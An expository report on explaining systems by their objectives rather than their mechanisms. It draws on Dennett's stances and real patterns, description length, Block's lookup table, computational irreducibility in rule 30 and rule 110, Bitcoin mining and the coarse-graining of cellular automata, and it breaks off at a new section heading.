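# Explaining optimized systems by their objectives rather than their mechanisms

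## What it means to explain a system by its goal

People can explain much of what complicated systems do in two ways. They can trace how a system's parts produce its behavior, step by step. Or they can name what the behavior achieves and point out that it achieves this well compared with the system's other options. Biologists do the second when they explain a trait by reproductive success, and economists do it when they explain a price by incentives. In this report, "explanation by objective" means this second kind of explanation, which uses the objective, the available options and the environment, but not the internal steps.

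A chess program can be explained by either route. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, once moved a bishop to g5. Members of an online forum for chess programmers discussed the move in *AlphaZero*, a thread on the program's best play. One member, zullil, gave the position to Cfish, a program derived from the free chess engine Stockfish. Cfish found the bishop move after about 20 minutes, at a search depth of 45 half-moves.

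The long explanation of why Cfish picked the bishop move goes through its calculations. The program lists the legal moves, the replies to each, the answers to those replies, and so on. It scores the position at the end of each line, then passes the scores back up the tree, assuming that each side picks whatever is best for itself. A shortcut called alpha-beta search lets it skip branches that can no longer change the choice. After 20 minutes the bishop move had the highest score. A complete version of this explanation would list every position the program visited, which is far too many for anyone to read. It would also cover only that run, because the search used 20 parallel threads, which, as zullil remarked, made it highly non-deterministic. A second run would probably have visited different positions in a different order.

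The short answer is that Cfish picks moves that win, and moving the bishop to g5 gives the best chance of winning. If the move is that strong, the same answer explains why the second run chose it, and why AlphaZero did too, using a different kind of calculation. But the answer does not explain what makes the move strong or what Cfish would do with a faulty memory chip.

### Objective, mechanism, policy

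A system's objective, also called its goal or aim, is the quantity or outcome that its behavior maximizes or brings about, according to a given explanation. Its mechanism is its parts and the steps by which they produce that behavior. A policy is a rule that gives the system's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. A policy fully describes the system's behavior but not its mechanism, so two chess programs with entirely different code have the same policy if they would make the same move in every position.

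A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes that represents an objective. For chess, 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss will do. When a learning system trains on such numbers, the usual term is reward function. Optimization is any process that finds, among the available options, ones that score higher on the objective. Put together, a strict explanation by objective amounts to the claim that in situation *s* the system takes the action *a* with the highest value of

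EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *s*, *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P is the probability of each outcome after that action, and U is its utility. Suppose a risky move wins 60% of the time and loses 40%, while a quiet one wins 30%, draws 65% and loses 5%. The risky move is worth 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 and the quiet one 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25, so a player with this utility function plays the quiet move. A player who must win today, and for whom a draw is as bad as a loss, plays the risky one. The formula has a place for the options, the environment (through P) and the objective (through U). It has none for the mechanism.

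In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon (1996) made a similar division for human-made things. He described purpose as a relation between a goal, the character of the artifact, and the environment in which the artifact performs. Defining a clock as something for telling time, as a child might, starts from the goal, while describing its gears starts from the artifact. An explanation by objective keeps the goal and the environment but describes the artifact only by what it can do.

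### The physical, design and intentional stances

The best-known treatment of this choice between descriptions is *Intentional Systems*, by the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971). His main example was a chess computer, and he asked how its opponent might predict its moves. He distinguished three strategies, or stances, each resting on a different assumption.

From the physical stance, one predicts an object's behavior from its physical state and the laws of nature. People predict a falling stone this way and need nothing more. Because this stance assumes the least, only that one has the state and the laws right, it is the only one from which a person can predict a malfunction, except in machines designed to fail. In principle, one could also predict the chess computer's reply by following the electrical energy through the machine, but Dennett considered this "a pointless and herculean labor".

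The design stance predicts what an object will do by assuming that each part does its job, and ignores what the object is made of. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gave the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell from a glance at the outside when it will ring, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. The parts can be described at different levels of detail. A programmer might treat a chess computer as a set of strategy-generators, as multipliers and dividers, or as transistors, and in each case predicts its behavior by assuming that those units work. The stance is unreliable when that assumption fails, so someone who wants to know what an alarm clock does when full of liquid helium has to use physics.

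The intentional stance treats the object as a rational agent. One works out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world, and what desires it ought to have, given its purpose. One then predicts that it will do whatever those beliefs imply will serve its desires. Dennett applied this even to a thermostat, and the philosopher Jonathan Bennett spelled out the case in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. If the thermostat closes its switch at noon, then on this reading it wanted the room at 65 degrees, noticed that the room was colder, and believed that closing the switch would warm it. The chess computer's opponent works out the computer's best move under the rules and plays expecting it to make that move.

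That expectation assumes that the machine works as designed, as the design stance does, and also that the design is optimal. Dennett therefore called these predictions precarious. They fail when the design has a weak spot, when the predictor is wrong about the machine's information or goals, when the goals do not single out one best move, or when the predictor is not good enough at chess to find it. Still, he thought in 1971 that the best chess computers had become too complex for even their designers to understand from the design stance, so an opponent had few other ways to predict their moves.

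Dennett's reply to the many readers who find it silly to talk of a thermostat's beliefs was that a person who speaks instead of a computer's "information-store and goal-specifications" makes the same predictions. Explanation by objective uses this plainer vocabulary. It is also somewhat broader than the intentional stance, since it covers things such as market prices, where there may be no single agent to hold the beliefs.

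A more serious worry is that the strategy works on anything. Dennett raised it himself, using the example of the lectern in his lecture room. One could describe the lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will not move. Dennett answered that this description adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and tailored the beliefs and desires to fit. Bennett also required what he called unity. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and he could not believe that physiology would reveal anything common to all of them and absent from the rest of its behavior. The goal of getting food groups them and supports predictions that one could not otherwise make. By that standard the thermostat barely qualifies, since a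 single sensor and switch account for everything it does. Bennett's test seems more useful in practice, because one can apply it before making any predictions.

### Where goal-like behavior comes from

A system can behave as though it had a goal because somebody built it to achieve that goal. A thermostat is a pure case, since nothing in it weighs alternatives. An engineer who wanted rooms to stay at a steady temperature arranged its parts to keep them there.

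Selection among variants can also produce a system that can be explained by its goal, even if no one intended the result. Dennett imagined visitors to a distant planet who find unfamiliar things moving about and multiplying on its surface. If natural selection has shaped these creatures, the visitors can expect them to respond to common events in ways that favor survival and propagation. The visitors can work out which dangers and resources matter and begin to predict the creatures' behavior without knowing anything about their insides. Training a neural network resembles selection in this respect. According to Google DeepMind (2018), AlphaZero began with random play and improved over millions of games against itself, learning from wins, losses and draws. Its programmers gave it the rules but no advice on strategy.

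Planning inside the system is a separate matter. A planner represents its options and their likely results, compares them, and acts on the comparison. Cfish did this for 20 minutes over the bishop move, and people do it when they choose a route home.

These sources often occur together, and Stockfish has all of them. Its developers mean it to win. The encyclopedia article *Stockfish (chess)* describes how they accept or reject each change to its playing code after tens of thousands of test games against an older version, which is selection by results. During a game, the program also plans. The same kind of explanation by objective applies in each case, because it refers only to what the behavior achieves among the available options. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on Dennett's view for readers in AI safety, separates two answers to the question of why the intentional stance works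 on a system. One is the history of design or evolution that shaped the system, and the other is the machinery that now produces its behavior. A person can be confident of the first answer and have no idea about the second. As-if optimization is the term for behavior that fits the maximization of an objective, whether or not anything inside the system computes it.

Chess programs have kept the same goal while their mechanisms changed greatly. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes two ways of scoring a position. The older method used chess concepts that experts had written in by hand, and the newer one uses a neural network trained on the evaluations of millions of positions. The Stockfish documentation rates the older method about 250 Elo points lower, a gap at which the stronger side would be expected to score roughly 81% of the points, and the developers deleted it in August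 2023. AlphaZero's mechanism differs even more. ChessBase, a chess news site, reported that it ran some 900 times slower than Stockfish but played better. The explanation that a program plays to win applies to all of these systems, even though an explanation of their calculations would have to be rewritten for each one.

Some things look goal-directed but have none of these sources behind them. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois floated tiny nickel spheres on water and applied an alternating magnetic field. The spheres formed chains, and the chains formed snake-like structures that pumped water out at both ends. When a snake picked up a plastic bead, the bead blocked the flow at one end, and the snake began to swim and collect loose spheres, moving faster as it grew. Onlookers found it hard not to see it as a hungry predator. In *Contextual emergence of intentionality*,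 Peter beim Graben (2018) points out that mechanics, electrodynamics and fluid dynamics completely explain the swimmers. He argues that they still behave as if rational, since they settle on optimal pathways for dissipating the energy the field supplies. If so, their behaviour fits the objective of dissipating energy rather than satisfying hunger. Treating a swimmer as a hunter lets us predict that it will take in a nearby sphere, but gives us no reason to expect it to find a way around a barrier, because no designer, selection process or plan ever tied its movements to catching spheres.

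### Predicting actions, predicting outcomes, and being able to repair

Knowing a system's goal helps much more with outcome prediction, which is forecasting the result the system will reach, than with action prediction, which is forecasting the step it will take next. For example, a club player facing a modern chess engine can't predict its next ten moves but can be nearly certain that it will win.

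Knowing a system's goal helps somewhat in predicting its actions. Dennett noted that a typical chess position has very many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen with anything to be said for them. Knowing that a player aims to win therefore rules out most moves, even when it does not identify the one the player will choose. An observer cannot use this method to predict a stock trader's exact orders, but may be very sure that the trader will not buy utilities today.

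The advantage can be large when predicting outcomes. Dennett imagined a contest between an ordinary human and a Martian who knows the position of every particle and can compute everything from physics. Both observe Mrs. Gardner answering the telephone. Her husband is apparently coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will stop in the drive within an hour and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian reaches the same forecast only by computing every turn of the journey, including the moment when the car slows at an intersection and avoids a collision. The human can ignore these details because a driver who wants to get home will correct for most of what happens on the road. The human's forecast will still fail if the car breaks down, since Mrs. Gardner's conversation gives no information about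 the engine.

That limit matters most to anyone who has to do more than predict. Dennett assigned the stances to different jobs. A chess computer's opponent takes the intentional stance, its redesigner the design stance and its repairman the physical stance. Knowing that the program aims to win helps its opponent but is nearly useless for finding a fault in its circuits. Knowing a system's goal does give some control from the outside, because one can change the system's options or the information that reaches it. Dennett observed that people design better traps by thinking about what an animal knows and wants. Similarly, a lamp beside a thermostat will keep a room cold by warming its sensor. But knowing the goal does not show how to alter the system itself or under what conditions it will stop pursuing that goal.

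### Reliability and hidden objectives

Dennett's condition for relying on an explanation by objective was that there must be reason to suppose the system's design is optimal, and reason to doubt that predicting its behavior from its design or physics is practical. This is a good start, but it leaves open how much a goal must shorten the description of behavior to be worth using, what we can predict from a goal about a process that has no computational shortcut, and how far short of the optimum a system can fall before the method fails. Being near the optimum also has a drawback, since behavior close to the best possible reveals little about the mechanism behind it.

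A system's objective can stay hidden even from people who can see that the system is succeeding at something. This is rarely a problem with a chess engine, because the rules define winning, but it soon arises with other systems. Dennett pointed out that a thermostat's control unit, wired to other inputs and outputs, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so inspecting the unit alone would not reveal its purpose. Behavior can be ambiguous too. Dennett described a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, and everyone expects it to go for the cheese. If it runs toward the cat, an observer can still assume it is rational by saying that it failed to see the cat or cared more about something else. Dennett acknowledged that we attribute beliefs and desires together, and revising one can account for almost any surprise in the other. The known needs of mice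 limit such revisions. An observer has much less information to limit them when a system is unfamiliar, its needs are unknown, and nobody wrote down its objective.

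## Goals as real patterns that shorten a description

Treating a chess computer as an agent helps its opponent, but nobody gains anything by treating a lectern that way. This leaves open whether the computer's goal is a fact about the computer or only a convenience for people who cannot follow its circuits. Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) approached that question through a simpler one about printed dots.

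### Bar codes in noise

Dennett printed six frames of 900 dots each, all with the same program. It alternated ten black dots with ten white dots, which gives five evenly spaced black bars, and spoiled some of the dots at random. In frame D the bars are almost perfect. Frames A and C have 25% noise, and frame F looks like static. Dennett thought frame F does not contain the bars, even though the same program produced it, because a pattern has to be something an observer could in principle pick out.

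Dennett made this exact by asking how many bits it takes to send a frame to someone else. Listing the color of every dot in turn, which he called the bit map, takes 900 bits and works for any frame. A shorter message can describe frame D by giving the rule for the bars and then the few dots that break it. Following the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, Dennett counted data as random if nothing shorter than the bit map reproduces them exactly. A real pattern exists if some description is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

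That last clause does a lot of work. Pointing to one dot among 900 takes about 10 bits, so listing the exceptions one by one stops paying after about 90 of them. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, the list runs to some 2,200 bits, more than twice the bit map. A cleverer code gives the number of exceptions and then a serial number for their arrangement. Its cost is roughly

900 × H(*p*), where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

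and *p* is the share of wrong dots. That comes to about 73 bits at 1%, 730 at 25% and the full 900 at 50%. So the bars in a frame with a quarter of its dots wrong do pass Dennett's test, with modest savings, though the obvious way of describing them fails it.

The philosopher Tyler Millhouse illustrated the same gradual loss with a checkerboard image at six levels of noise. According to Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?*, each file was 65 KB before compression, and the compressed files were 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB.

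An approximate description is often enough. "Bar code with 25% noise" is very short and fits both A and C, although their dots differ. Dennett imagined two people, Jones and Brown, betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple rule, expects many errors and looks for odds that allow for them. Brown has found some order in Jones's errors and uses a much more complicated rule that is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown thinks his pattern is the more real one. Jones points to his winnings, which may be larger because easy calculations let him place more bets. Engineers make the same choice as Jones when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's. Dennett saw no need to choose between Jones's pattern and Brown's.

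### Gliders, eaters and a chess player

Dennett's next example was the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on a grid of square cells, each on or off, and time advances in ticks. A cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbors are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, the cell is on at the next tick. Otherwise, it is off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict every later state of the grid without error.

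In Conway's Game of Life, a glider is a pattern of five "on" cells that changes shape and, after four ticks, returns to its original shape one cell further along the diagonal. To find where a glider will be after 400 ticks, someone using the rule has to work out at least the 25 cells in and around it at every tick, which takes at least 10,000 applications of the rule. Someone who knows about gliders can divide 400 by four and move the shape 100 cells along the diagonal. Treating the glider as a moving object saves this work, even though the cells themselves only turn on and off.

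The shortcut is less reliable than the rule because stray debris can destroy a glider. So can an eater, an arrangement that consumes a glider in four ticks and then repairs itself. A forecast about a glider must therefore assume that nothing gets in its way.

Gliders and eaters are also enough, in principle, to build a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program, including one that plays chess. Dennett cited an estimate of about 10¹³ cells for a self-reproducing version. An observer who didn't know what the machine was would see a mass of flickering dots. An observer who guessed that it was playing chess, and had worked out which streams of gliders stood for which moves, could predict the next stream by looking for a good move. Otherwise, they would have to compute a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. The shortcut fails if the program plays badly or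 if debris breaks the machine.

### From dots to desires

Dennett claimed that ordinary talk of beliefs and desires works the same way. If you throw a brick at someone, they will duck, and you can predict this because they see the brick and don't want it to hit them. Nobody will ever predict it by tracing light to the eye and signals from there to the muscles. The argument then runs:

1. Data contain a real pattern whenever some description of them is shorter than the bit map.
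2. Beliefs and desires give much shorter descriptions of what people, animals and some machines do, with a tolerable rate of error.
3. So beliefs and desires, and goals with them, are real patterns in behavior.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that such a pattern could be real only if the brain contained matching structures, with noise laid over them afterwards, as Dennett's program had laid noise over perfect bars. Dennett answered with another set of frames. He scattered black dots densely around five positions, then repeatedly picked three neighboring dots at random and gave them all the majority color. Fairly sharp bars appeared, although the program had never drawn any. He argued that selection can similarly produce orderly conduct from many small causes, so the brain need not contain explicit rules of good thinking, just as a bird's wing does not contain explicit rules of aerodynamics.

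Goals shorten descriptions in large part by leaving out information. "He ordered 500 shares" doesn't say how the man moved his fingers, and nobody can recover the movements from it. Millhouse's *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) objects that Dennett treats simple high-level models as compressed versions of detailed behavior, and argues that data-science practice complicates this interpretation.

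Chess allows a fairer count because we can require a description to give the exact moves. Dennett estimated that the intentional stance usually rules out about 90% of legal moves. If players always chose from the remaining tenth, recording a move would take log₂ 10, or about 3.3, fewer bits, which saves some 130 bits over 40 moves. But reading the record requires a program that works out which moves are in that tenth. If that program takes up ten kilobytes, the bits saved exceed its size only after about 600 games. By this count, the goal of winning greatly shortens the description of a large archive of games, but not that of a single game.

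### Real, or only useful?

An instrumentalist accepts that goals shorten descriptions but still considers them useful fictions. Dennett had compared beliefs to centers of gravity, and Peter Smith replied in a review that the Earth and the Moon do not really attract each other as two points, however well the calculation works. Some of Dennett's earlier wording made the instrumentalist view harder for him to resist. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote his 1987 sketch of an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs or desires.

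In *True Believers*, Dennett answers a worry that Robert Nozick had made vivid, that believing is in the eye of the beholder. Suppose Martians can compute Wall Street days ahead, down to the ink marks that record the closing Dow Jones average, without using beliefs and desires. People would then seem to be believers only for observers who need that shortcut. Dennett asked what happens when these Martians watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors. They predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But countless other movements, even by other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Martians who don't see this have missed something about the market itself.

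They could compute all the other cases too, but they would then have to notice that each is an order for 500 shares, which means finding the pattern. So the reply seems to show that the grouping does not depend on the observer's limitations. It doesn't quite show that the grouping has to mention desires, since a list of what counts as an order might be enough.

Dennett's restaurant sign is better evidence on that point. A "Free Lunch" sign should draw more people in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its meaning should affect the crowd more than changing its color or lettering. The sign works through what people come to believe and what they want, so a restaurant owner can use it to change what they do.

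Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, defends Dennett by asking where instrumentalism would stop. An atom-by-atom description of a small sealed box of water needs about 6 × 10²⁴ numbers and never mentions a fluid, while the theory of fluids needs only a few smooth functions. If this makes the water a fiction, then atoms are fictions too, because they rest on deeper physics, and so are scientists. Wallace instead counts a higher-level thing as real when theories that include it explain and predict well. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because physicists have largely derived the behavior of fluids from that of atoms, but only fragments of such a derivation exist for thought.

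Others think Dennett's test lets in too much. McAllister (2026) points out in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* that any data set is the sum of any chosen pattern and a remainder. He argues that we cannot use savings in description length to distinguish real patterns from bogus ones. Suppose one cause leaves the same trace in two experiments. Describing the trace gives the shortest account of the data in the first experiment, but in the second, the surrounding causes happen to make a meaningless pattern do better. The cause operates in both, so brevity is a poor test for it. McAllister concludes that all patterns have an equal claim to be real.

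Dennett had planned to reply to each chapter of the book containing this argument but died before he could, according to *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), a University of Arizona interview with Millhouse. His dot example suggests how he might have answered. Frames D and F had the same cause, but he denied that F contained the bars because his test concerned what an observer could get out of the data rather than what had produced them. In *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, Andersen (2024) gives a related reply to critics who invent perverse patterns that satisfy the definition, saying that the bare definition was never supposed to sort the good examples from the silly ones.

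If so, a goal can qualify as "real" fairly easily. Astrology still fails because, as Dennett remarked, people have got rich by selling its patterns but never by betting on them. But a goal could pass and still be hardly worth knowing. In practice, it matters more how much the goal shortens the description and how often it gives wrong predictions, and formal scores of goal-directedness are meant to measure something like this. Dennett declined to say whether his view was realism or instrumentalism.

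### Two patterns that fit equally well

Two patterns found in the same data are often compatible. McAllister's example is sea level, which bulges at the equator because the Earth rotates and is also about 150 meters higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because gravity varies.

Accounts of a system's goals can conflict more seriously. Dennett imagined Jones and Brown interpreting a woman called Ella. Their accounts of her beliefs and desires mostly agree and do equally well over the years, but Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If Brown is right, Jones can attribute his error to noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett held that both patterns may be real, with no deeper fact about which of them gives her actual beliefs. He rejected the philosopher Donald Davidson's comparison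 of rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius because rival interpretations can make different predictions.

This will not satisfy anyone who is worried about Ella. Dennett conceded that a close look at the last moments would favor Brown, and that enough detail earlier on might have allowed a correct prediction. He added that anyone who goes into such detail has given up the intentional stance for the design or physical stance. Perhaps they have, but they were right to do so. How much error is tolerable depends on the harm it would do, and two accounts that are equally good on average can still differ in the case that matters most.

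### A lookup table with a goal

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Whatever a person types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins that way and prints the next line. Block thought it would have no intelligence, however well it talked. Suppose all its replies come from conversations in which someone is trying to sell a car. "It is trying to sell a car" then describes the replies far more briefly than a list of the stored conversations does, so by Dennett's definition the goal is a real pattern.

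Dennett held that anything is a believer if the intentional stance reliably predicts a large amount of its behavior. He also thought that this standard severely limits how such a system can work inside. Adding ten percent more inputs or behaviors tends to make a system's design more complex by orders of magnitude, and the problem is worst for a lookup table. With 1,000 sensible remarks available at each of 20 turns in a conversation, the table would need 10⁶⁰ branches, more than there are atoms in the Earth. Any system people actually meet that talks this well must therefore work in a more compact way.

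That deals with the practical worry, but Block's argument only requires that the table be possible. It seems better to accept that the table has the goal in the as-if sense, since its replies fit the goal because somebody selected them. Knowing this goal doesn't tell us how the machine works, and it gives us no reason to expect the machine to keep trying to sell once the conversation runs longer than any in the table.

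### Does the description language decide?

The length of a description depends on the language. If a language has the name "F" for frame F, one letter is enough to send it. Dennett replied that a system of names has to cover every possible frame, and with 2⁹⁰⁰ frames the names get as long as the bit map. In any language, fewer than one frame in 500 can have a description at least ten bits shorter than the bit map, because there are too few short descriptions.

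One can still choose a description language that favors a particular frame, but a standard theorem limits the effect. The lengths of the shortest descriptions in two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a constant, which depends on the length of the program needed to translate between them. The constant hardly matters for years of recorded behavior, but for 900 dots or one game of chess it can be larger than the entire reduction in description length.

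Millhouse's objection in *Really Real Patterns* (2021) concerns an earlier step, in which someone interprets a physical system as data. The Santa Fe Institute's account of the paper cites researchers who scanned a dead salmon's brain and found a signal that correlated with social perspective-taking. Millhouse proposes that the more complex the interpretation a pattern requires, the less real it is. Interpretations are simpler when the physical states they group together resemble each other and differ from the rest.

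Dennett has a partial reply. Once an observer has fixed which gliders stand for which chess moves, they can keep using the same scheme to predict new moves. A scheme that reads a chess game into the changing temperature of a rock would normally need a new entry for every move, so it couldn't be used to predict anything. The reply is only partial because the rock's scheme could contain a chess program that turns each temperature reading into a good move. The forecast that the rock will play well would then keep coming true, even though the program chooses the moves. Counting the length of the interpretation, as Millhouse does, reveals the problem because the program adds to that length.

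A similar limit applies to the goals one can attribute to a person. In Dennett's example, someone defends a failed account of Ella by saying that she didn't think the gun was loaded, because she mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil. That belief needs another to explain it, and each addition makes the account longer, when the reason for mentioning her goals was to keep it short.

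## What a goal can predict when a mechanism has no shortcut

A short description can be slow to use. Dennett's test for a real pattern is based on the number of bits in a description, regardless of how long it takes to make predictions from it. This makes little difference for a glider in the Game of Life, whose later positions are quick to work out. But some systems follow rules that fit in two sentences, and nobody has found a way to predict their later states without computing every step in between.

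### Rule 30

A cellular automaton is a set of cells that all change color by the same local rule. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has spent decades studying the simplest ones, which consist of a single row of black and white cells. In the automaton he numbered rule 30, a cell takes the color of its left neighbor if the cell itself and its right neighbor are both white. Otherwise, it takes the opposite of its left neighbor's color.

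Suppose the first row has one black cell and each new row appears under the last. The pattern grows into a triangle that has some regularity on the left but looks random elsewhere, including in the column directly under the first cell. *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019) reports 500,025,038 black cells among the first billion in that column. The rule and the starting row describe the column completely, so by Dennett's measure it contains an excellent pattern. But a computer that finds the billionth color by running the rule needs about a billion billion cell updates.

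Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), called a process computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its behavior without going through almost as many steps as the process itself takes. The motion of an idealized planet is reducible, because a formula gives its position on any date without tracing the earlier orbit. Automata that draw nested patterns are also reducible. Wolfram found the color of a cell after a million steps by running a second automaton for only 20 steps, working from the 20 binary digits of 1,000,000. Minor savings don't make a process reducible in this sense. For example, anyone can tell at once that a cell outside the triangle drawn by the rule 30 automaton is white. Wolfram called this superficial reducibility.

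### What is proved and what is conjectured

Nobody has proved that rule 30 is irreducible. Wolfram looked hard for a shortcut, made little progress, and came to suspect there was none. In 2019 he offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about the center column, including whether finding its *n*th cell always takes at least on the order of *n* steps. The questions were still open in September 2026. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) rules out small versions of the shortcut that works for nested patterns. A finite-state machine that reads the binary digits of *n*, last digit first, and gives the color of the *n*th cell would need at least 8,191 states, though a machine that large might exist. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) shows that the column can't settle on one color forever, but it could still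 settle into a longer repeating pattern.

More is known about rule 110, another automaton of the same kind. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) gives a procedure for turning any Turing machine into a starting row for rule 110. The automaton is therefore universal, meaning it can run any program, as the Game of Life can. Wolfram argued that no program can systematically predict a universal system faster than the system runs, because the system could run a copy of that program, which would then have to predict itself faster than it runs. Running a copy takes extra time, though, so the argument doesn't rule out modest savings. It also doesn't apply to every run, since an all-white row stays white under rule 110.

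*The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011) reports that predicting *t* steps of rule 110 is P-complete. This means that even an enormous number of parallel processors can't make the prediction drastically faster unless they can do the same for every problem that an ordinary computer solves in reasonable time, which most computer scientists doubt.

Wolfram's wider claim is that almost any system whose behavior is not obviously simple is universal, and therefore irreducible. This claim, which he calls the Principle of Computational Equivalence, is a conjecture supported by many examples. He writes that he "strongly suspects" irreducibility lies behind most of the complex behavior people see in nature.

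### How a goal could help

Irreducibility would seem to rule out useful prediction, but a goal may offer a way around it:

1. Nobody can predict the exact course of some processes without running them.
2. Optimization confines the results of such a process to a small set, whatever path it takes.
3. So someone who knows the objective can predict that set without running the process.

The gaps in the proofs matter little here because an observer who currently has no shortcut is in much the same position whether or not one is ever found.

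Bitcoin mining is a clean example. A miner is a computer that looks for an input whose hash begins with a required number of zero bits. A hash function turns any input into a string of fixed length, 256 bits in Bitcoin's case, and the slightest change to the input scrambles the whole string. Suppose the miner needs 20 zero bits (Bitcoin itself requires many more). If the bits behave like coin flips, each try succeeds with probability 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576, so the search takes about a million tries on average. The chance of having found nothing after *k* tries is

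(1 − 2⁻²⁰)^*k* ≈ e^(−*k*/1,048,576),

which is about 37% after 1,048,576 tries and less than 1% after five million. Nobody knows how to predict the winning input substantially faster than by trying inputs. But everyone knows that its hash will begin with 20 zeros.

A successful search finds what it was looking for by definition, so the informative part of that last prediction is that the miner will succeed. Its objective alone can't establish that. If the miner had only a million inputs to try, there would be a 39% chance that none of them worked. If a bug made it look for ones instead of zeros, it would reliably find the wrong thing. Confidence that it will succeed comes from the statistics of the hash function, a large supply of inputs and a program that works correctly. Past successes would also be good evidence, especially since anyone can check one by computing a single hash.

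We can predict an outcome from a system's goal only if we have independent evidence that the system is competent at achieving it. For example, one could declare that rule 30's objective is to make the billionth cell of its center column black, but that would give no reason to think black is more likely than white.

The conclusion also requires that people can easily see what the objective implies. For a miner, "begins with 20 zeros" describes everything that matters about the result. Knowing that a chess engine will play a winning move is much less helpful to someone who can't tell which moves win, which is why strong engines still surprise their opponents.

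### Asking coarser questions

A system may be easy to predict roughly even when it is impossible to predict exactly. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tested this on all 256 of Wolfram's elementary automata in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004). These automata are rules for a row of two-colored cells, in which each cell's next color depends only on its own color and those of its nearest neighbors.

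They divided the row into blocks of *N* cells and looked for a projection *P*, a rule that turns each block into one coarse cell and throws away the rest of the information. They then needed a coarse automaton *B* that made two routes agree for every possible starting row. One route runs the original automaton *A* for *N* steps and then projects the result. The other projects first and runs *B* for a single step. In symbols,

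*P*(*A*ᴺ(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃)) = *B*(*P*(*x*₁), *P*(*x*₂), *P*(*x*₃)),

where the *x*'s are three neighboring blocks and *A*ᴺ gives the state of the middle one after *N* steps.

Rule 146, for instance, produces seemingly random patterns. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into blocks of three and treated each block as one coarse cell, which is black only if all three of its cells are black. The coarse cells then follow rule 128, in which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbors are black. A solid black stretch therefore loses one coarse cell at each end per coarse step. We can work out, without running either automaton, that a stretch 100 coarse cells wide will be gone after 50 coarse steps, or 150 steps of rule 146.

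The method worked for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and color reversals, so this approach also failed on Wolfram's favorite example, rule 30. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), suspected that these rules failed only because they lacked the computing power to search further. The number of two-color projections to check is 2^(2ᴺ) − 2, which is 65,534 for blocks of four cells and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for blocks of seven. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, reached blocks of seven by rejecting unworkable projections early. They found 56 new coarse-grainings from one elementary rule to another, all with blocks of five or six, but could not prove that none remained.

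These descriptions vary widely in how much information they lose. Some differences between blocks have no lasting effect on the original automaton, so dropping them does no harm, but it may not simplify the description much. For example, a block of six cells in rule 110 has 64 possible states, and the coarse version still needs 63. The projection of rule 146 onto rule 128 simplifies far more because it drops differences that do have lasting effects. A small change to the starting row can spread without limit through the detailed pattern while the coarse pattern stays the same.

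Rule 110 was the only elementary rule known to be universal, and its simplest coarse version is trivial. The sequence white-black-white-black-white can occur in the starting row but never afterwards, so if a coarse cell is black only for that sequence, every coarse cell is white after one step. This prediction about a universal system is correct but of little use. More interestingly, Israeli and Goldenfeld reduced a universal automaton with 14 colors to four colors that never change and that keep track of three kinds of lasting structure. But the designers of the 14-color automaton had specified only part of its rule table, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps with instructions to leave the cell as it was, which must have made the reduction easier.

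*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) goes further and calls Wolfram's message misleading. The air molecules in a room move chaotically, but at a larger scale the air obeys the simple gas law *pV* = *nRT*. The paper concludes that irreducibility reflects our failure to identify the relevant variables. This seems right for gases but too strong as a general claim. Better variables let people ask an easier question, but they don't make the exact question about rule 110 any easier.

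Israeli and Goldenfeld derived these coarse predictions from the automaton's own rule, without reference to a goal, and required them to hold for every starting row. A prediction from an objective has no such derivation, so evidence of the system's competence has to justify it. Israeli and Goldenfeld also found that each automaton allows only certain projections, which may not include the feature an observer cares about.

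### Rules selected for a target

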